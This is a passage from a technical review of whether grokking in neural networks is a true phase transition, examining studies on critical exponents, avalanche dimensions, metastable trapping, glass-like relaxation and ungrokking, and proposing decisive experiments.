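The boundary may also depend on how long training lasts. Weight decay shrinks the weights at a limited speed, so below some value there isn't enough time for it to work. Verma used this to estimate the threshold at 0.0124, which is inside the confidence interval. The estimate uses a constant fitted to one run, and with constants from two of five seeds it falls outside the interval. If the mechanism is right, longer training would lower the threshold, and the boundary would reflect the time limit more than a singularity.

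Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, claims a "sharp phase boundary" at a weight decay near 1.0. The study covers 384 settings of a network with two hidden layers, with one seed each. It tested only four weight decay values: 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 and 3.0. The evidence for sharpness is that the share of networks that grok rises from below 60 to above 95 percent within a factor of three in weight decay, which is a single step between tested values. The study does not test whether the boundary narrows with size.

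The study is more useful as a guide to what to vary. Among the runs that grokked, doubling the training fraction shortened the time to generalization by a factor of about 4, while doubling the width shortened it by a factor of only 1.2. The width estimate comes from just three widths.

### Sharpening over time

A later size scan by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, also uses p as the size. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons on seven moduli, in 350 runs, and recorded the epoch at which each run first reached 50 percent test accuracy. The spread of these epochs, divided by their mean, shrinks roughly as p^(−0.7). When they stretched the time axis accordingly, the test accuracy curves for the different moduli overlapped.

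Chen and colleagues obtained a cleaner collapse than Bi and colleagues, but it bears on a different question because their control variable is the training epoch, which is not a control parameter in the physicists' sense. They treat the epoch as an effective inverse temperature and compare the rate of narrowing with critical exponents from a renormalization calculation.

The time to generalize can become more consistent between runs in larger tasks without any transition. If it depends on an average over many training examples, random differences between runs partly cancel, and they cancel more as the number of examples grows. If p² examples contributed independently, the relative spread would shrink as 1/p. The measured spread shrinks more slowly, so this simple averaging doesn't fully explain it, but the narrowing alone doesn't imply a singularity. At a fixed training fraction, the scan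 supports sharpening in time as p grows, but it doesn't replicate the shared boundary in the training fraction.

### What a decisive experiment would need

A stronger test could extend the basic plan of Bi and colleagues to primes of 1,000 or more. For p = 1,009, 40 percent of the table is about 407,000 examples. Matching the number of passes through the training data at p = 397 would take about 260,000 steps. An even better test would also train every network for several lengths of time and check that the boundary stops moving.

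Each setting would also need many data splits, with several seeds per split. A coarse-sweep setting with 50 seeds took two to four hours on an A100, a common AI chip. Repeating the 130 addition settings with ten splits each would take about 2,600 to 5,200 A100 hours. That is a lot of computing for a small group, though not for a large laboratory.

The range of training fractions should be wide enough to include the threshold as it changes with p. If the threshold falls as (ln p)/p, the number of examples divided by p·ln p is the better control parameter, and the experiment should test whether the rise narrows relative to the threshold at each p. A second series should increase the width of the network along with p. If the results differ from those at fixed width, the boundary depends on the network's capacity and not only on the task.

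The order parameter should be a quantity whose zero has a clear meaning, such as the share of the network's output that comes from the correct Fourier terms. Its fluctuations should be compared with those expected from several kinds of crossover, including ones in which fluctuations grow quickly before levelling off. It would help to choose these alternatives and decide which results would count as failure before training the largest networks, then check which fit predicts those networks' results.

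Experimenters could also test the order of the transition by changing the training fraction in both directions. They would add examples to a network that has memorized its data, remove examples from one that has generalized, and train each until it stops changing. If the two networks end in different states at the same fraction, and the difference persists with longer training and in larger systems, this would be direct evidence of a first-order transition. Tian reports a hint that both states can occur at the same fraction. When networks were trained on 20 percent of the table for p = 127, small learning rates led to solutions that generalize, and a larger one led to a solution that doesn't.

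## Critical exponents measured in trained networks

If grokking is a continuous transition, it should have measurable critical exponents, and different networks might share them, as different materials do.

Chen and colleagues, whose size scan over seven moduli showed sharpening in time, took this work furthest. In October 2026 they used the renormalization group, a method from physics, to calculate five exponents from the neurons of a trained network, and also measured the same five directly. The two sets differ by only 1 to 10 percent. But most of this agreement comes from a single number, and the direct measurements depend heavily on where one places the transition.

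### Coarse-graining

Coarse-graining replaces a system with a less detailed version of itself. In the spin chain described earlier, two neighbours are about 55 times as likely to point the same way as to point opposite ways. Ignoring every second spin leaves a chain whose neighbours were originally two places apart, and these are only 27 times as likely to agree as to disagree. Repeating the step gives ratios of 14, 6.9, 3.5, 1.9, 1.2 and 1.02. After seven steps, each remaining spin represents 128 of the original ones and is almost independent of its neighbours. The coupling shrinks towards zero from any finite starting value, which is why the chain has only a crossover.

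A system with a continuous transition has a fixed point, a set of couplings that coarse-graining leaves unchanged. If the couplings differ slightly from the fixed point, the difference grows at each step. Suppose merging spins in pairs multiplies the difference by Λ = 2^y. Each step also halves the correlation length, measured in units of the new spacing, so the correlation length diverges as the difference to the power −1/y, which gives ν = 1/y. *Universality of Winning Tickets* (2021) describes the renormalization group as a dynamical system whose behaviour near a fixed point gives the exponents. Systems that approach the same fixed point belong to one universality class and share its exponents, because repeated coarse-graining erases their microscopic differences.

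### Placing neurons on a line

Hidden neurons have no positions, so nothing in a network determines which of them are neighbours. Chen and colleagues had to construct an order. Their network has 500 hidden neurons that square their summed input, and it learns addition modulo 97 from half of the table with a weight decay of 15. They trained it 30 times with different starting weights and data splits, and every run reached 99 percent test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182. The calculation has five steps:

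1. **Spins.** A neuron's spin is the sum of the squares of its incoming and outgoing weights.
2. **Couplings.** The coupling between two neurons is the second derivative of the training loss with respect to their spins, which comes from the loss Hessian. It is large if both neurons respond to the same training examples and have similar output weights.
3. **Order.** Each neuron i gets a coordinate vᵢ that makes the sum of |Jᵢⱼ|·(vᵢ − vⱼ)² over all pairs as small as possible for a fixed overall spread, where Jᵢⱼ is the coupling. Strongly coupled neurons therefore end up close together. Only their order on the line matters afterwards.
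4. **Merging.** Pairs of neighbours become 250 blocks. A block's spin is the average of its two neurons' spins, and the coupling between two blocks is the sum of the four couplings between their neurons.
5. **Fitting.** Two numbers, K₁ and K₂, summarize the couplings. They are the average strengths between nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Chen and colleagues computed both before and after merging at 13 epochs and five values of weight decay, which gave 65 points, and fitted a linear map.

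The map has the form

K′ = c + T·K,

where T is a 2 by 2 matrix with rows (−0.446, 2.717) and (0.869, 0.401). Its eigenvalues are −1.616 and 1.571. Both are larger than 1 in size, so merging magnifies a small difference in any direction. Changing the weight decay moves the couplings mostly along the direction of the second eigenvalue, so Chen and colleagues treat that direction as the magnetic field and the other as the temperature. The base-2 logarithms of the two sizes are y_t = 0.692 for temperature and y_h = 0.652 for the field.

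The exponents follow from how the free energy per spin, f, changes when the number of spins halves:

f(t, h) = ½·f(2^(y_t)·t, 2^(y_h)·h),

where t and h are the distances from the transition in temperature and field. Repeating the step until the first argument reaches 1 shows that f is proportional to |t|^(1/y_t) at h = 0. The heat capacity is a second derivative of f, so it diverges as |t|^(−α) with α = 2 − 1/y_t. The other formulas are β = (1 − y_h)/y_t, γ = (2y_h − 1)/y_t, ν = 1/y_t and δ = y_h/(1 − y_h).

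### One number behind five exponents

The diagonal entries of T almost cancel, so its trace is only −0.045. If the trace were exactly zero, the two eigenvalues would have equal size and opposite sign, ±1.593, and y_t and y_h would both be 0.672. The last column of the table gives the exponents calculated from this value.

| Exponent | What Chen and colleagues measured | Direct | From the map | From y = 0.672 alone |
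|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | Growth of the variance of the training loss | 0.549 | 0.556 | 0.512 |
| β | Change in the total squared weight norm | 0.545 | 0.503 | 0.488 |
| γ | Decline of the variance of that norm | 0.480 | 0.438 | 0.512 |
| ν | Narrowing of the transition with the modulus p | 1.400 | 1.444 | 1.488 |
| δ | Response of the norm to weight decay | 2.001 | 1.870 | 2.048 |

The direct values differ from the map's by 5.9 percent on average, and from those in the last column by 6.7 percent. Setting y to 2/3, without using any network, also gives an average difference of 5.9 percent. The table therefore shows agreement on one number rather than five. The small gap between the two eigenvalues still carries some information, since swapping their roles would raise the differences to between 9 and 19 percent.

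That one number is also poorly determined. The fit gives most weight to points near epoch 145 and weight decay 15. The weight falls to 0.21 one step away in epoch and 0.05 one step away in weight decay, so five of the 65 points have 97 percent of the total weight. Those five points provide ten measured numbers to fit the map's six unknowns. They also lie roughly along a line in the field direction, so the temperature eigenvalue, which determines α and ν, depends on their small scatter across that line. The fit's condition number of 208 also indicates that small errors in the couplings could change the result considerably. Repeating the fit with a wider weighting window would show how stable the eigenvalues are.

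The negative eigenvalue is odd because it means a difference in temperature changes sign every time neurons merge. Chen and colleagues attribute this to describing 500 by 500 couplings with only two numbers. They avoid the sign change by considering two merging steps at once, which leaves the exponent the same. The standard formulas also apply only at a fixed point, where merging leaves the couplings unchanged, but the fit is centred on the epoch at which test accuracy rises fastest, and its free constant c allows the merged couplings there to differ from the original ones.

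### A chain with long-range couplings

The formulas with d = 1 treat the neurons as a one-dimensional chain, and the formula for ν also assumes short-range interactions. But the nearest neurons are only 2.1 times as strongly coupled as the farthest. Some of this difference comes from the ordering method, which tries to place strongly coupled neurons close together. When the neurons are ordered randomly, the average coupling doesn't change with distance, but a stricter control would apply the same ordering method to a matrix with shuffled entries.

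A chain can have a transition above zero temperature only if its couplings are long-range, but the exponents change if the range is too long. *Universality Diagram of Phase Transitions in Long-range Statistical Systems* (2025) explains that exponents take their mean-field values above an upper critical dimension. In magnets, a longer range lowers this dimension, and a chain is above it if its couplings fall off with distance r more slowly than 1/r^1.5. If the neurons' couplings followed a power law, a drop by a factor of 2.1 from the nearest to the farthest would correspond to about 1/r^0.17, which is slow enough for mean-field exponents. Mean-field theory would then predict α = 0, β = 1/2, γ = 1 and δ = 3, of which only β is close to the measured value.

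### How the direct measurements depend on the window

The direct measurements use training time in place of temperature, with t = (e − 145)/145 at epoch e. Chen and colleagues fitted α to epochs 107 to 133, γ to epochs 153 to 171 and β to epochs 180 to 256. These windows don't overlap, and each covers only about a factor of three in |t|.

In a magnet, the susceptibility peaks at the transition. Here the variance of the weight norm peaks at epoch 118, before epoch 145, where the fitted power law would make it infinite. The exponent depends strongly on which epoch is taken as the transition. With the transition at epoch 145, an exponent of 0.480 means that the variance falls by a factor of 1.76 between epochs 153 and 171. If time is measured from the peak at epoch 118 instead, the same fall gives an exponent of about 1.4.

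The window for β begins when most or all of the runs have already generalized, and it extends to t = 0.77, far from any critical point. The order parameter is also a problem, because a magnetization is zero on one side of the transition, whereas the weight norm is positive throughout. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the norm's value at epoch 145, but any smooth curve can be made zero at a point this way. A norm that approached its final value exponentially, with a time constant of 58 epochs, would have the same average slope on a logarithmic plot over the window as a power law with exponent 0.545, although it would bend.

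The direct exponents come from separate fits but roughly satisfy relations that hold at real critical points, which counts in their favour. The sum α + 2β + γ should be 2 and is 2.12. The product β(δ − 1) should equal γ, but the product is 0.546 and γ is 0.480. Error bars, and fits with different windows and centres, would show how strong this evidence is.

The best-supported exponent is ν, which comes from the size scan over seven moduli. The rescaled accuracy curves overlap well at the map's value of 1.444. The best overlap is at ν = 1.50 for the average accuracy curves and at 1.39 for the spread of generalization epochs. But the scan varies the size of the task and keeps the network at 500 neurons, whereas the map merges neurons at a fixed modulus. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that both involve the same kind of scaling.

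The paper calls its correspondences with thermodynamics operational definitions, not identities, because trained networks are not samples from a thermal equilibrium. It also acknowledges that differences between runs combine the effects of starting weights, optimization and data split, and that its optimizer, AdamW, applies weight decay separately from the gradient of the loss, so weight decay doesn't literally act as a field in the energy. The paper presents the calculation as an effective description of grokking.

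### Self-organized criticality

The exponents of Chen and colleagues describe a transition that an experimenter reaches by choosing the right epoch and weight decay. Other systems reach a critical state without tuning, which physicists call self-organized criticality. When sand falls slowly onto a pile, the slope steepens until sand slides off as fast as it arrives. In models of such piles, one more grain can then set off an avalanche of almost any size, and the sizes follow a power law. In a related model of earthquakes, a block that accumulates too much stress slips and passes some of it to its neighbours, which may slip in turn.

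In April 2026 the physicist Ping Wang applied the earthquake model to gradients in two papers. The method places a network's N parameters at the nodes of a random graph that has nothing to do with the network's own wiring. A parameter is active if its gradient is among the largest tenth. It then gives up 30 percent of its gradient, divided equally among its neighbours in the graph, which may become active too. This continues for at most 20 rounds, and the avalanche size is the total number of activations. Comparing networks of different sizes gives an effective dimension D, defined by

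largest avalanche ∝ N^D.

In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, D rises from 0.90 to 1.20 as networks with 81 to 2,001 parameters learn XOR, a task without separate test data. In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, D falls from 1.12 to 0.92 as transformers with 6,635 to 115,003 parameters grok addition modulo 59, but it again rises on XOR. Both papers interpret the crossing of D = 1 as a critical transition.

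The method largely builds in a D near 1, because about a tenth of the parameters are active at the start in a network of any size, so doubling N doubles the initial activity. Independent random gradients also gave D ≈ 1 in Wang's control experiments. At grokking, the relationship between avalanche size per parameter and network size changes. On modular addition, avalanches per parameter are 41 percent larger in the largest transformers than in the smallest when D is 1.12, and 20 percent smaller when D is 0.92. This may well reflect a real but modest change in how gradients are correlated.

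The distribution of avalanche sizes is weak evidence of criticality for a similar reason. On modular addition it has a heavy tail whose cutoff grows as N^1.02, but this exponent is close to the value for random gradients. In the XOR study, the average avalanche grows as N^1.15 and the largest as N^1.00. These growth rates can't both continue in ever larger networks, because the average can't exceed the maximum. The rates are also averages over a period in which D changes, so they don't describe a single critical state.

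### Why the opposite directions matter

The XOR study associates generalization with D above 1, where gradients are more strongly coordinated across large networks. On modular addition, generalization comes with D below 1, so neither side of 1 indicates generalization in every task. Wang's second paper suggests that D = 1 attracts the training dynamics and that the two tasks approach it from opposite sides. But a system should stay at an attractor once it arrives, whereas D passes through 1 and settles on the other side. The paper also describes D = 1 as a boundary between memorization and generalization, which is a different idea from an attractor. These networks at most pass through a critical state, unlike a sandpile, which remains at its critical state as more sand arrives.

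The fact that D crosses 1 in opposite directions makes it less likely that the method always biases D the same way. But it also makes the claim harder to refute, because a quantity that starts near 1 may cross it in one direction or the other after any large enough change. Wang makes a stricter prediction that settings which prevent grokking should also prevent the crossing. D did stay above 1 in runs that failed to grok within the training budget, but those runs covered a wider set of network widths than the successful ones, and D depends on which sizes are compared.

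The measured crossing is also fragile. Networks of different widths grok at epochs between 29 and 3,000, so Wang aligned each run to its own grokking epoch before computing D. Without this alignment, the crossing isn't visible. At the moment of grokking, D is already 0.89 ± 0.03 for p = 59 and 0.91 ± 0.03 for p = 47. Allowing the avalanches to affect training shifts D by up to 0.14 on modular addition, which is more than D differs from 1 on either side of the transition.

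Another drawback of D as an order parameter is that it is defined over a range of network sizes rather than for a single network. Testing whether the change in D sharpens with size would require several separate ranges of sizes, each wide enough to fit an exponent.

### Comparing the exponents

The table lists exponents from different studies of grokking, including solvable models.

| Study | Quantity | Varied | Exponent |
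|---|---|---|---|
| Žunkovič and Ilievski | Test error | Training time | 1 in one model, (D + 1)/2 in D dimensions in another |
| Levi and colleagues | Delay, apart from a logarithm | Dimensions per example | 2 |
| Beck and colleagues | Delay in reaching 90 or 95 percent accuracy | Dimensions per example | 1.3 or 1.6 |
| Verma | Time to grok | Weight decay | 0.757 |
| Bi and colleagues | Narrowing with p (ν) | Fraction of data | 0.3 to 2 |
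| Chen and colleagues | Narrowing with p (ν) | Training time | 1.4 |

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports another exponent. It tracks spectral entropy, which is high when a spectrum is spread evenly, and finds that the time left until grokking is proportional to the entropy's distance from a threshold, raised to the power 1.65. The paper describes this as consistent with critical slowing down, but the formula implies that the entropy falls faster as it nears the threshold, whereas critical slowing down would make it fall more slowly. The fit explains about half of the variation in the remaining time, and the paper presents it as a practical forecasting tool, not a precise law.

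These exponents are not evidence of a single universality class, which would require the same exponent to have the same value in every system. Most can't be compared because they describe how different quantities change with different variables. The closest match in the table is ν, where Chen and colleagues' value of 1.4 falls within Bi and colleagues' range. But that range is wide enough to include most plausible values, and one study varies training time while the other varies the amount of data.

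Some exponents in the solvable models depend on the data or on the chosen accuracy level, which is also a reason to doubt that one universality class could cover all cases of grokking. There may be several classes, as Beck and colleagues suggested.

Bi and colleagues came closest to testing universality directly by training the same transformer on addition, subtraction and multiplication. The estimated exponents differed by more than their statistical errors. The three operations may belong to different universality classes, but the difference could also be an effect of small sizes, because the primes spanned less than a factor of ten. They therefore make no claim about universality.

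## Experiments on barriers, trapping and slow relaxation

Critical exponents are a test for continuous transitions, whereas a first-order transition should produce metastable states, hysteresis, and waiting times that depend on the height of a barrier. Small linear networks show signs of all three when researchers vary the weight decay. Researchers disagree about whether a barrier also delays grokking.

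### Transitions driven by weight decay

Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved that the order of a phase transition in linear networks depends on the network's depth. They studied how the lowest possible training loss, including the weight-decay penalty, changes with the strength of weight decay. It changes smoothly without hidden layers, but has a second-order transition with one hidden layer and a first-order transition with two or more. The transition is between a best network that has learned something and one whose weights are all zero.

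Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, extended this to networks with several outputs. For suitable data, the loss splits into a separate term for each of the modes that Saxe and colleagues described. Suppose a mode has strength η in the data and each of L layers multiplies it by σ, so that the network's version has strength λ = σ^L. Weight decay of strength β costs βσ²/2 per layer, and the mode adds

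(λ − η)²/2 + (Lβ/2)·λ^(2/L)

to the loss, apart from a constant.

With two layers, the penalty is βλ. The only minimum is at λ = η − β, and it moves continuously to zero as β rises to η. With three layers, the penalty is proportional to λ^(2/3), whose slope is infinite at λ = 0. For η = 0.8 and β = 0.2, raising λ from 0 to 0.001 reduces the error term by 0.0008 but adds 0.003 to the penalty. The unlearned state, λ = 0, is therefore a local minimum at every positive β. If β is small enough, a barrier separates it from a second minimum at a larger λ. The table gives the values for three layers and η = 0.8.

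| Weight decay β | λ in the learned state | Loss compared with the unlearned state | Barrier to learning | Barrier to unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.69 | −0.197 | 0.0008 | 0.198 |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | −0.087 | 0.006 | 0.094 |
| 0.295 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.32 | 0.34 | +0.020 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| 0.36 | none | none | none | none |

The two states have equal loss at β = 0.295, and the learned state reaches its spinodal at 0.351. The unlearned state has no spinodal. Without noise, a network whose weight decay rises slowly would therefore lose the mode at 0.351 and not relearn it when the weight decay falls again. Ladewig and colleagues changed the weight decay in both directions. Their plots for two hidden layers show a separate branch for the reverse direction, which is the closest result to a full hysteresis loop in recent work.

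Ziyin and Ueda take the limit of zero noise rather than infinitely many parts, so these jumps don't require a large network. The lowest point of a smooth landscape can jump from one valley to another even if the landscape has only one variable. With any noise, a small network would spend some time in both valleys, so its averages would change smoothly. Ladewig and colleagues leave open whether the jumps become true thermodynamic transitions in large networks.

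Physicists had already used the high-temperature theory of the 1990s to find coexisting states in networks with weight decay. In *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks*, a single unit gains a second state with lower error when the scaled ratio of the number of examples to the temperature reaches 12. This state becomes the stable one at about 15. If weight decay is too strong, the transition disappears.

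Nonlinear networks behave similarly in some respects. Ziyin and Ueda saw the same orders of transition in networks with tanh units, but they don't expect their theory to cover ReLU units, which are not smooth at zero. Ladewig and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and found distinct jumps in the effective rank of its weight matrices under strong weight decay. Below a weight decay of about 0.02, the strengths of individual modes no longer rose suddenly, and the linear description failed.

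### Networks started in a trapped state

Metastability makes the outcome depend on the starting point. Ziyin and Ueda trained networks with two hidden layers, starting one group from larger random weights and the other from smaller ones. One of the two groups got stuck in a local minimum over a wide range of weight decay values.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, by Ibrahim Talha Ersoy and Karoline Wiesner, uses such trapping to explain grokking. They trained a network with three linear layers and 170 parameters on data with two modes, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. They trapped the network by first training it with a weight decay just strong enough to remove the weaker mode, then lowering the weight decay to 0.32. The network stayed in the one-mode state for about 5,500 epochs before abruptly learning the second mode. It learned both modes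 in about 10 epochs when it started from random weights. When it started with neither mode, it learned them one after the other, which took more than 10,000 epochs in total.

If noise has to carry a system over a barrier of height ΔE, the average waiting time τ follows the Arrhenius law,

ln τ = constant + ΔE/T.

For SGD, the effective temperature T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Ersoy and Wiesner measured τ at five learning rates, with 50 seeds each, and found that ln τ was close to linear in batch size over learning rate, with an R² of 0.991 (1 would be a perfect line). This supports the law, but less strongly than the R² suggests, because the same plot would still have an R² of 0.91 if τ followed any power of the learning rate instead. They kept the batch size at 64, so they tested the predicted dependence on learning rate but not on batch size. The learning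 rate in the 5,500-epoch runs was also at least 16 times higher than any in the fit.

The slope of the line gives a barrier of 0.15, compared with the 0.003 they calculate along the easiest path. They attribute the difference to the 169 other directions in which the weights can move. But their correction for these directions is proportional to T, so dividing it by T gives a constant, which shifts the line without changing its slope. The loss formula above gives a barrier of 0.028, not 0.003, which reduces the discrepancy from a factor of 50 to about 5. The fitted barrier is proportional to the estimated temperature, so an error in that estimate could explain the rest.

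A more serious problem is that Ersoy and Wiesner describe the two-mode state as the global minimum, but by the formula the trapped state has the lower loss at a weight decay of 0.32. Noise should then remove the second mode more easily than add it. The two-mode state would have the lower loss if the weaker mode had a strength of 0.85 in the training sample instead of 0.8, which is possible with 512 examples. The caption of their plot gives the weight decay as 0.03. At that value the two-mode state would clearly have the lower loss, but the barrier would be only 0.00002.

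These runs had no gap between training and test error. To produce one, Ersoy and Wiesner trained on only 25 examples with a weight decay of 0.0025, again from the one-mode state. The test error stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 epochs and then dropped close to it. A barrier may not explain this delay, however, because a slow escape from near a saddle could take equally long without one. For a mode of strength 0.8, the formula gives a barrier of only about 10^(−8). The batch size was still 64, so a batch could hold the whole training set, in which case there would be no batch noise.

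The experiments therefore show that a network placed in a poor state can stay there for a long time and then leave abruptly. In ordinary grokking, the network instead starts from random weights and reaches the memorizing solution through training. The linear network cannot memorize its examples, and its training error never falls to zero. Ersoy and Wiesner argue that memorization is not necessary for grokking and may just be what partial progress through many modes looks like. To connect their mechanism to standard grokking, someone would have to show that memorizing networks are in a metastable state.

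### The direction of noise-driven jumps

Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, proved that in deep linear networks with weak enough weight decay and a small enough learning rate, SGD can jump from a state with more modes to one with fewer but never back. Each layer's gradient for a mode is proportional to the product of the other layers' weights for that mode. If all these weights are close to zero, both the gradient and its noise nearly vanish, and weight decay pulls the weights closer to zero. This result is a reason to doubt that batch noise helps a network add modes.

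Langevin noise is different because it pushes all weights, however small they are. Ziyin and Ueda added such noise and saw the loss of deeper networks rise slowly and then drop sharply, as expected when a system crosses a barrier. Because Langevin noise pushes even the smallest weights, Wang and Jacot consider Langevin dynamics an inadequate approximation of SGD. Their theorem doesn't directly contradict Ersoy and Wiesner, whose learning rates may be too large for it to apply and whose task is different. But if it extends to that task, the straight line in the Arrhenius plot must end at some learning rate, below which escape is impossible.

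The jumps that Wang and Jacot did observe resemble grokking in another way. Their network had to fill in a missing entry of a 2 by 2 table, given that the table has only one mode. The network started with two modes, and copies trained to fit the known entries got the missing one wrong. Around step 2,000, noise removed the second mode, and copies made after that got the missing entry right. Generalization came from a simpler solution here, but from an additional feature in Ersoy and Wiesner's network. Wang and Jacot warn, however, that the average wait for such a jump can be extremely long.

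### Measuring the entropy between memorization and generalization

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, searched for a barrier in a network that does grok. They trained a one-layer transformer on half of the table for addition modulo 67 and on two harder tasks, x² + y and x³ + xy² + y. The network learned addition and x² + y after a delay but never learned x³ + xy² + y.

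Entropy here means the logarithm of the volume of weight space in which networks have a given training loss and test accuracy. If a barrier separated memorization from generalization, networks with low training loss and intermediate test accuracy would take up an unusually small volume.

Random sampling would almost never find the rare low-loss networks, so Zhang and colleagues used Wang-Landau molecular dynamics. The weights move like particles with friction and random kicks. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the entropy for each combination of loss and accuracy. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate, and a force pushes the weights towards combinations with lower estimates. Eventually the weights visit all combinations about equally often, and the estimates match the true entropy up to a constant. For addition, this took 60 million steps, or about 6,000 GPU hours.

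They found no entropy barrier for either learnable task. At a given low training loss, networks that generalize occupied the largest volume, and ordinary training crossed no region of low entropy between memorization and generalization. The most common test accuracy also changed continuously with the training loss. They conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition and that memorizing networks are not even metastable.

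Zhang and colleagues compare grokking to the formation of glass. If a liquid cools quickly enough, its molecules slow down before they can form a crystal, and they remain disordered. The glass then drifts slowly towards equilibrium. In this analogy, training loss is the energy, fast memorization is the rapid cooling, and late generalization is the slow drift. When they held the weight norm at 30, which largely removes grokking, training stayed close to the equilibrium curve, as a slowly cooled liquid would. They also built an optimizer from their sampling method. With it, the model generalized in about 2,000 steps with almost no delay, while the weight norm kept growing.

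The missing barrier is good evidence against one version of the first-order account, in which generalizing networks are hard to reach because intermediate networks are rare. It is weaker evidence against other versions, because the entropy map counts all weights within fixed bounds equally and doesn't include the weight-decay penalty. In the deep linear network, that penalty creates the barrier, so this type of map would not show that barrier. The map also pools all networks with the same loss and accuracy, so it cannot show whether an easy path leads from a particular memorizing network to generalizing ones.

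The continuous curve does not exclude a first-order transition either. When ice melts, the fraction of liquid jumps when plotted against temperature but rises gradually when plotted against energy, because the two phases coexist while the ice absorbs heat. Zhang and colleagues plot accuracy against training loss, their counterpart of energy. They also used only one modulus, and a finite system has a smooth curve even if the transition is first-order. Finally, the transition that Rubin and colleagues describe concerns the overlaps of single neurons, and the network's average output changes gradually in the mixed phase.

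### Why the glass transition is not a true phase transition

Physicists define the glass temperature as the point below which a liquid relaxes too slowly to observe. Berthier, Ozawa and Scalliet (2019), in *Configurational entropy of glass-forming liquids*, explain that this temperature is lower for an experimenter who waits longer. Because its temperature depends on how long the experimenter waits, the ordinary glass transition is not a genuine phase transition. The liquid's structure also does not visibly change. Berthier and colleagues show two simulated liquids that look alike, although one relaxes in about 10^(−10) seconds and the other in about 100 seconds.

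There may still be a true transition at a lower temperature. As a liquid cools, the number of distinct disordered arrangements available to it falls sharply. Extrapolation suggests that the logarithm of this number, the configurational entropy, could reach zero above absolute zero. It does in mean-field theory, which becomes exact in infinitely many dimensions. For three dimensions, Berthier and colleagues call this a valid but unproven hypothesis, and simulations in two dimensions suggest that the transition occurs only at absolute zero.

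If grokking is like the ordinary glass transition, the boundary between networks that generalize and those that don't should keep moving as training gets longer. The earlier results on weight decay and training fraction are compatible with this, since the boundary in those experiments may depend on how long the networks were trained. In a first-order transition, the boundary would also move initially, while networks are still trapped, but it should settle where the two states are equally favourable.

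Zhang and colleagues don't test for other features of glass. For example, the relaxation time of many glass-forming liquids grows faster on cooling than the Arrhenius law with a fixed barrier predicts. Their account, which attributes the glassy state partly to a large excess of parameters, also fits poorly with *Comparing Dynamics* (2018), which found typical glassy behaviour in networks with too few parameters for their task. In that earlier study, networks with more than enough parameters slowed down because the loss became flat in more and more directions, and they then diffused along the bottom of the landscape without crossing barriers. Slow training does not require a barrier in either account, but the flat directions alone could explain the delay without any glass.

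### Ungrokking

Another way to look for metastability is to reverse grokking. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 until the models generalized, then continued training them on a small subset of the examples. If the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The researchers had predicted this effect, which they called ungrokking, before testing it.

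Varma and colleagues theorize that a memorizing and a generalizing circuit compete inside the network, and that weight decay favours whichever produces the same output with smaller weights. The memorizing circuit needs larger weights as examples are added, while the generalizing circuit does not, so at a critical dataset size the two are equally efficient. They confirmed both trends by training some networks on random labels, which the networks can only memorize, and others on large datasets.

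The final test accuracy fell sharply as the subset shrank. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. The theory predicts this, because the strength of weight decay does not affect which circuit is more efficient. In the deep linear network, by contrast, the strength of weight decay determines which state has the lower loss.

A sharp fall does not imply that a barrier separates the two circuits. In a simple model by Varma and colleagues, the weight norm of a circuit grows as the 1/κ power of its output, where κ plays the role of the number of layers. If the generalizing circuit supplies a share w of the output and the squared norms add up, the penalty is

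A·w^(2/κ) + B·(1 − w)^(2/κ),

where A and B are the squared norms each circuit would need to supply the whole output. This is the same power of 2/L as in the deep linear network. At the critical dataset size, A equals B. For κ = 3, an equal mixture then costs 26 percent more than either circuit alone, so there is a barrier and one should expect hysteresis. For κ = 1, the mixture costs half as much as either circuit alone, and the network would move smoothly from one to the other as the dataset size changes.

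Some networks did settle on a mixture. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random weights on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly more than the estimated critical size. In at least six, test accuracy rose late and ended at a middling level. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. The stable mixtures would favour the version without a barrier, but Varma and colleagues suspect that many of these networks would also have generalized with more training.

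### What a full loop would add

Ungrokking is half of the two-way test of the training fraction described earlier. The other half would add the examples back gradually to a network that has ungrokked. The runs from random weights are an imperfect substitute because those networks had never settled into memorization at a smaller dataset size. They still suggest that the return to generalization would be slow, since the critical size is well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had demonstrated grokking, and the time to grok rises extremely steeply as the dataset shrinks.

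A slow return could look like hysteresis even without a barrier. Repeating the loop at several speeds would help distinguish the two explanations. If the slowness comes from flat directions, the loop should close as the experimenter allows more time at each step. If it comes from the barrier of a first-order transition, the time needed to close the loop should grow exponentially with system size.

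Experiments should also vary the noise. Ersoy and Wiesner changed the learning rate, which affects both the noise and the speed of ordinary gradient descent. Changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate would mainly affect the noise. If a barrier causes the delay, halving the batch size should halve the part of ln τ that depends on the barrier. Without noise, even a tiny deep linear network could stay trapped forever, so a persistent hysteresis loop at one network size would not establish a thermodynamic transition.

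In recent experiments, Ladewig and colleagues varied weight decay, mostly in linear networks. No one seems to have published an experiment that takes training examples away from a transformer trained on modular addition until it reverts to memorization, and then restores them.

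## Controlled models of emergent abilities with a derived threshold

In grokking, a network trains on the same examples repeatedly, whereas language models see most of their training examples only once, and their emergent abilities appear as the amount of data or the size of the model grows. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model*, point out that real language models have no tractable infinite limit, so researchers can't determine theoretically whether such an ability appears at a sharp boundary or through a fast but smooth change. Several groups have therefore built models simple enough that they can calculate where an ability should appear.

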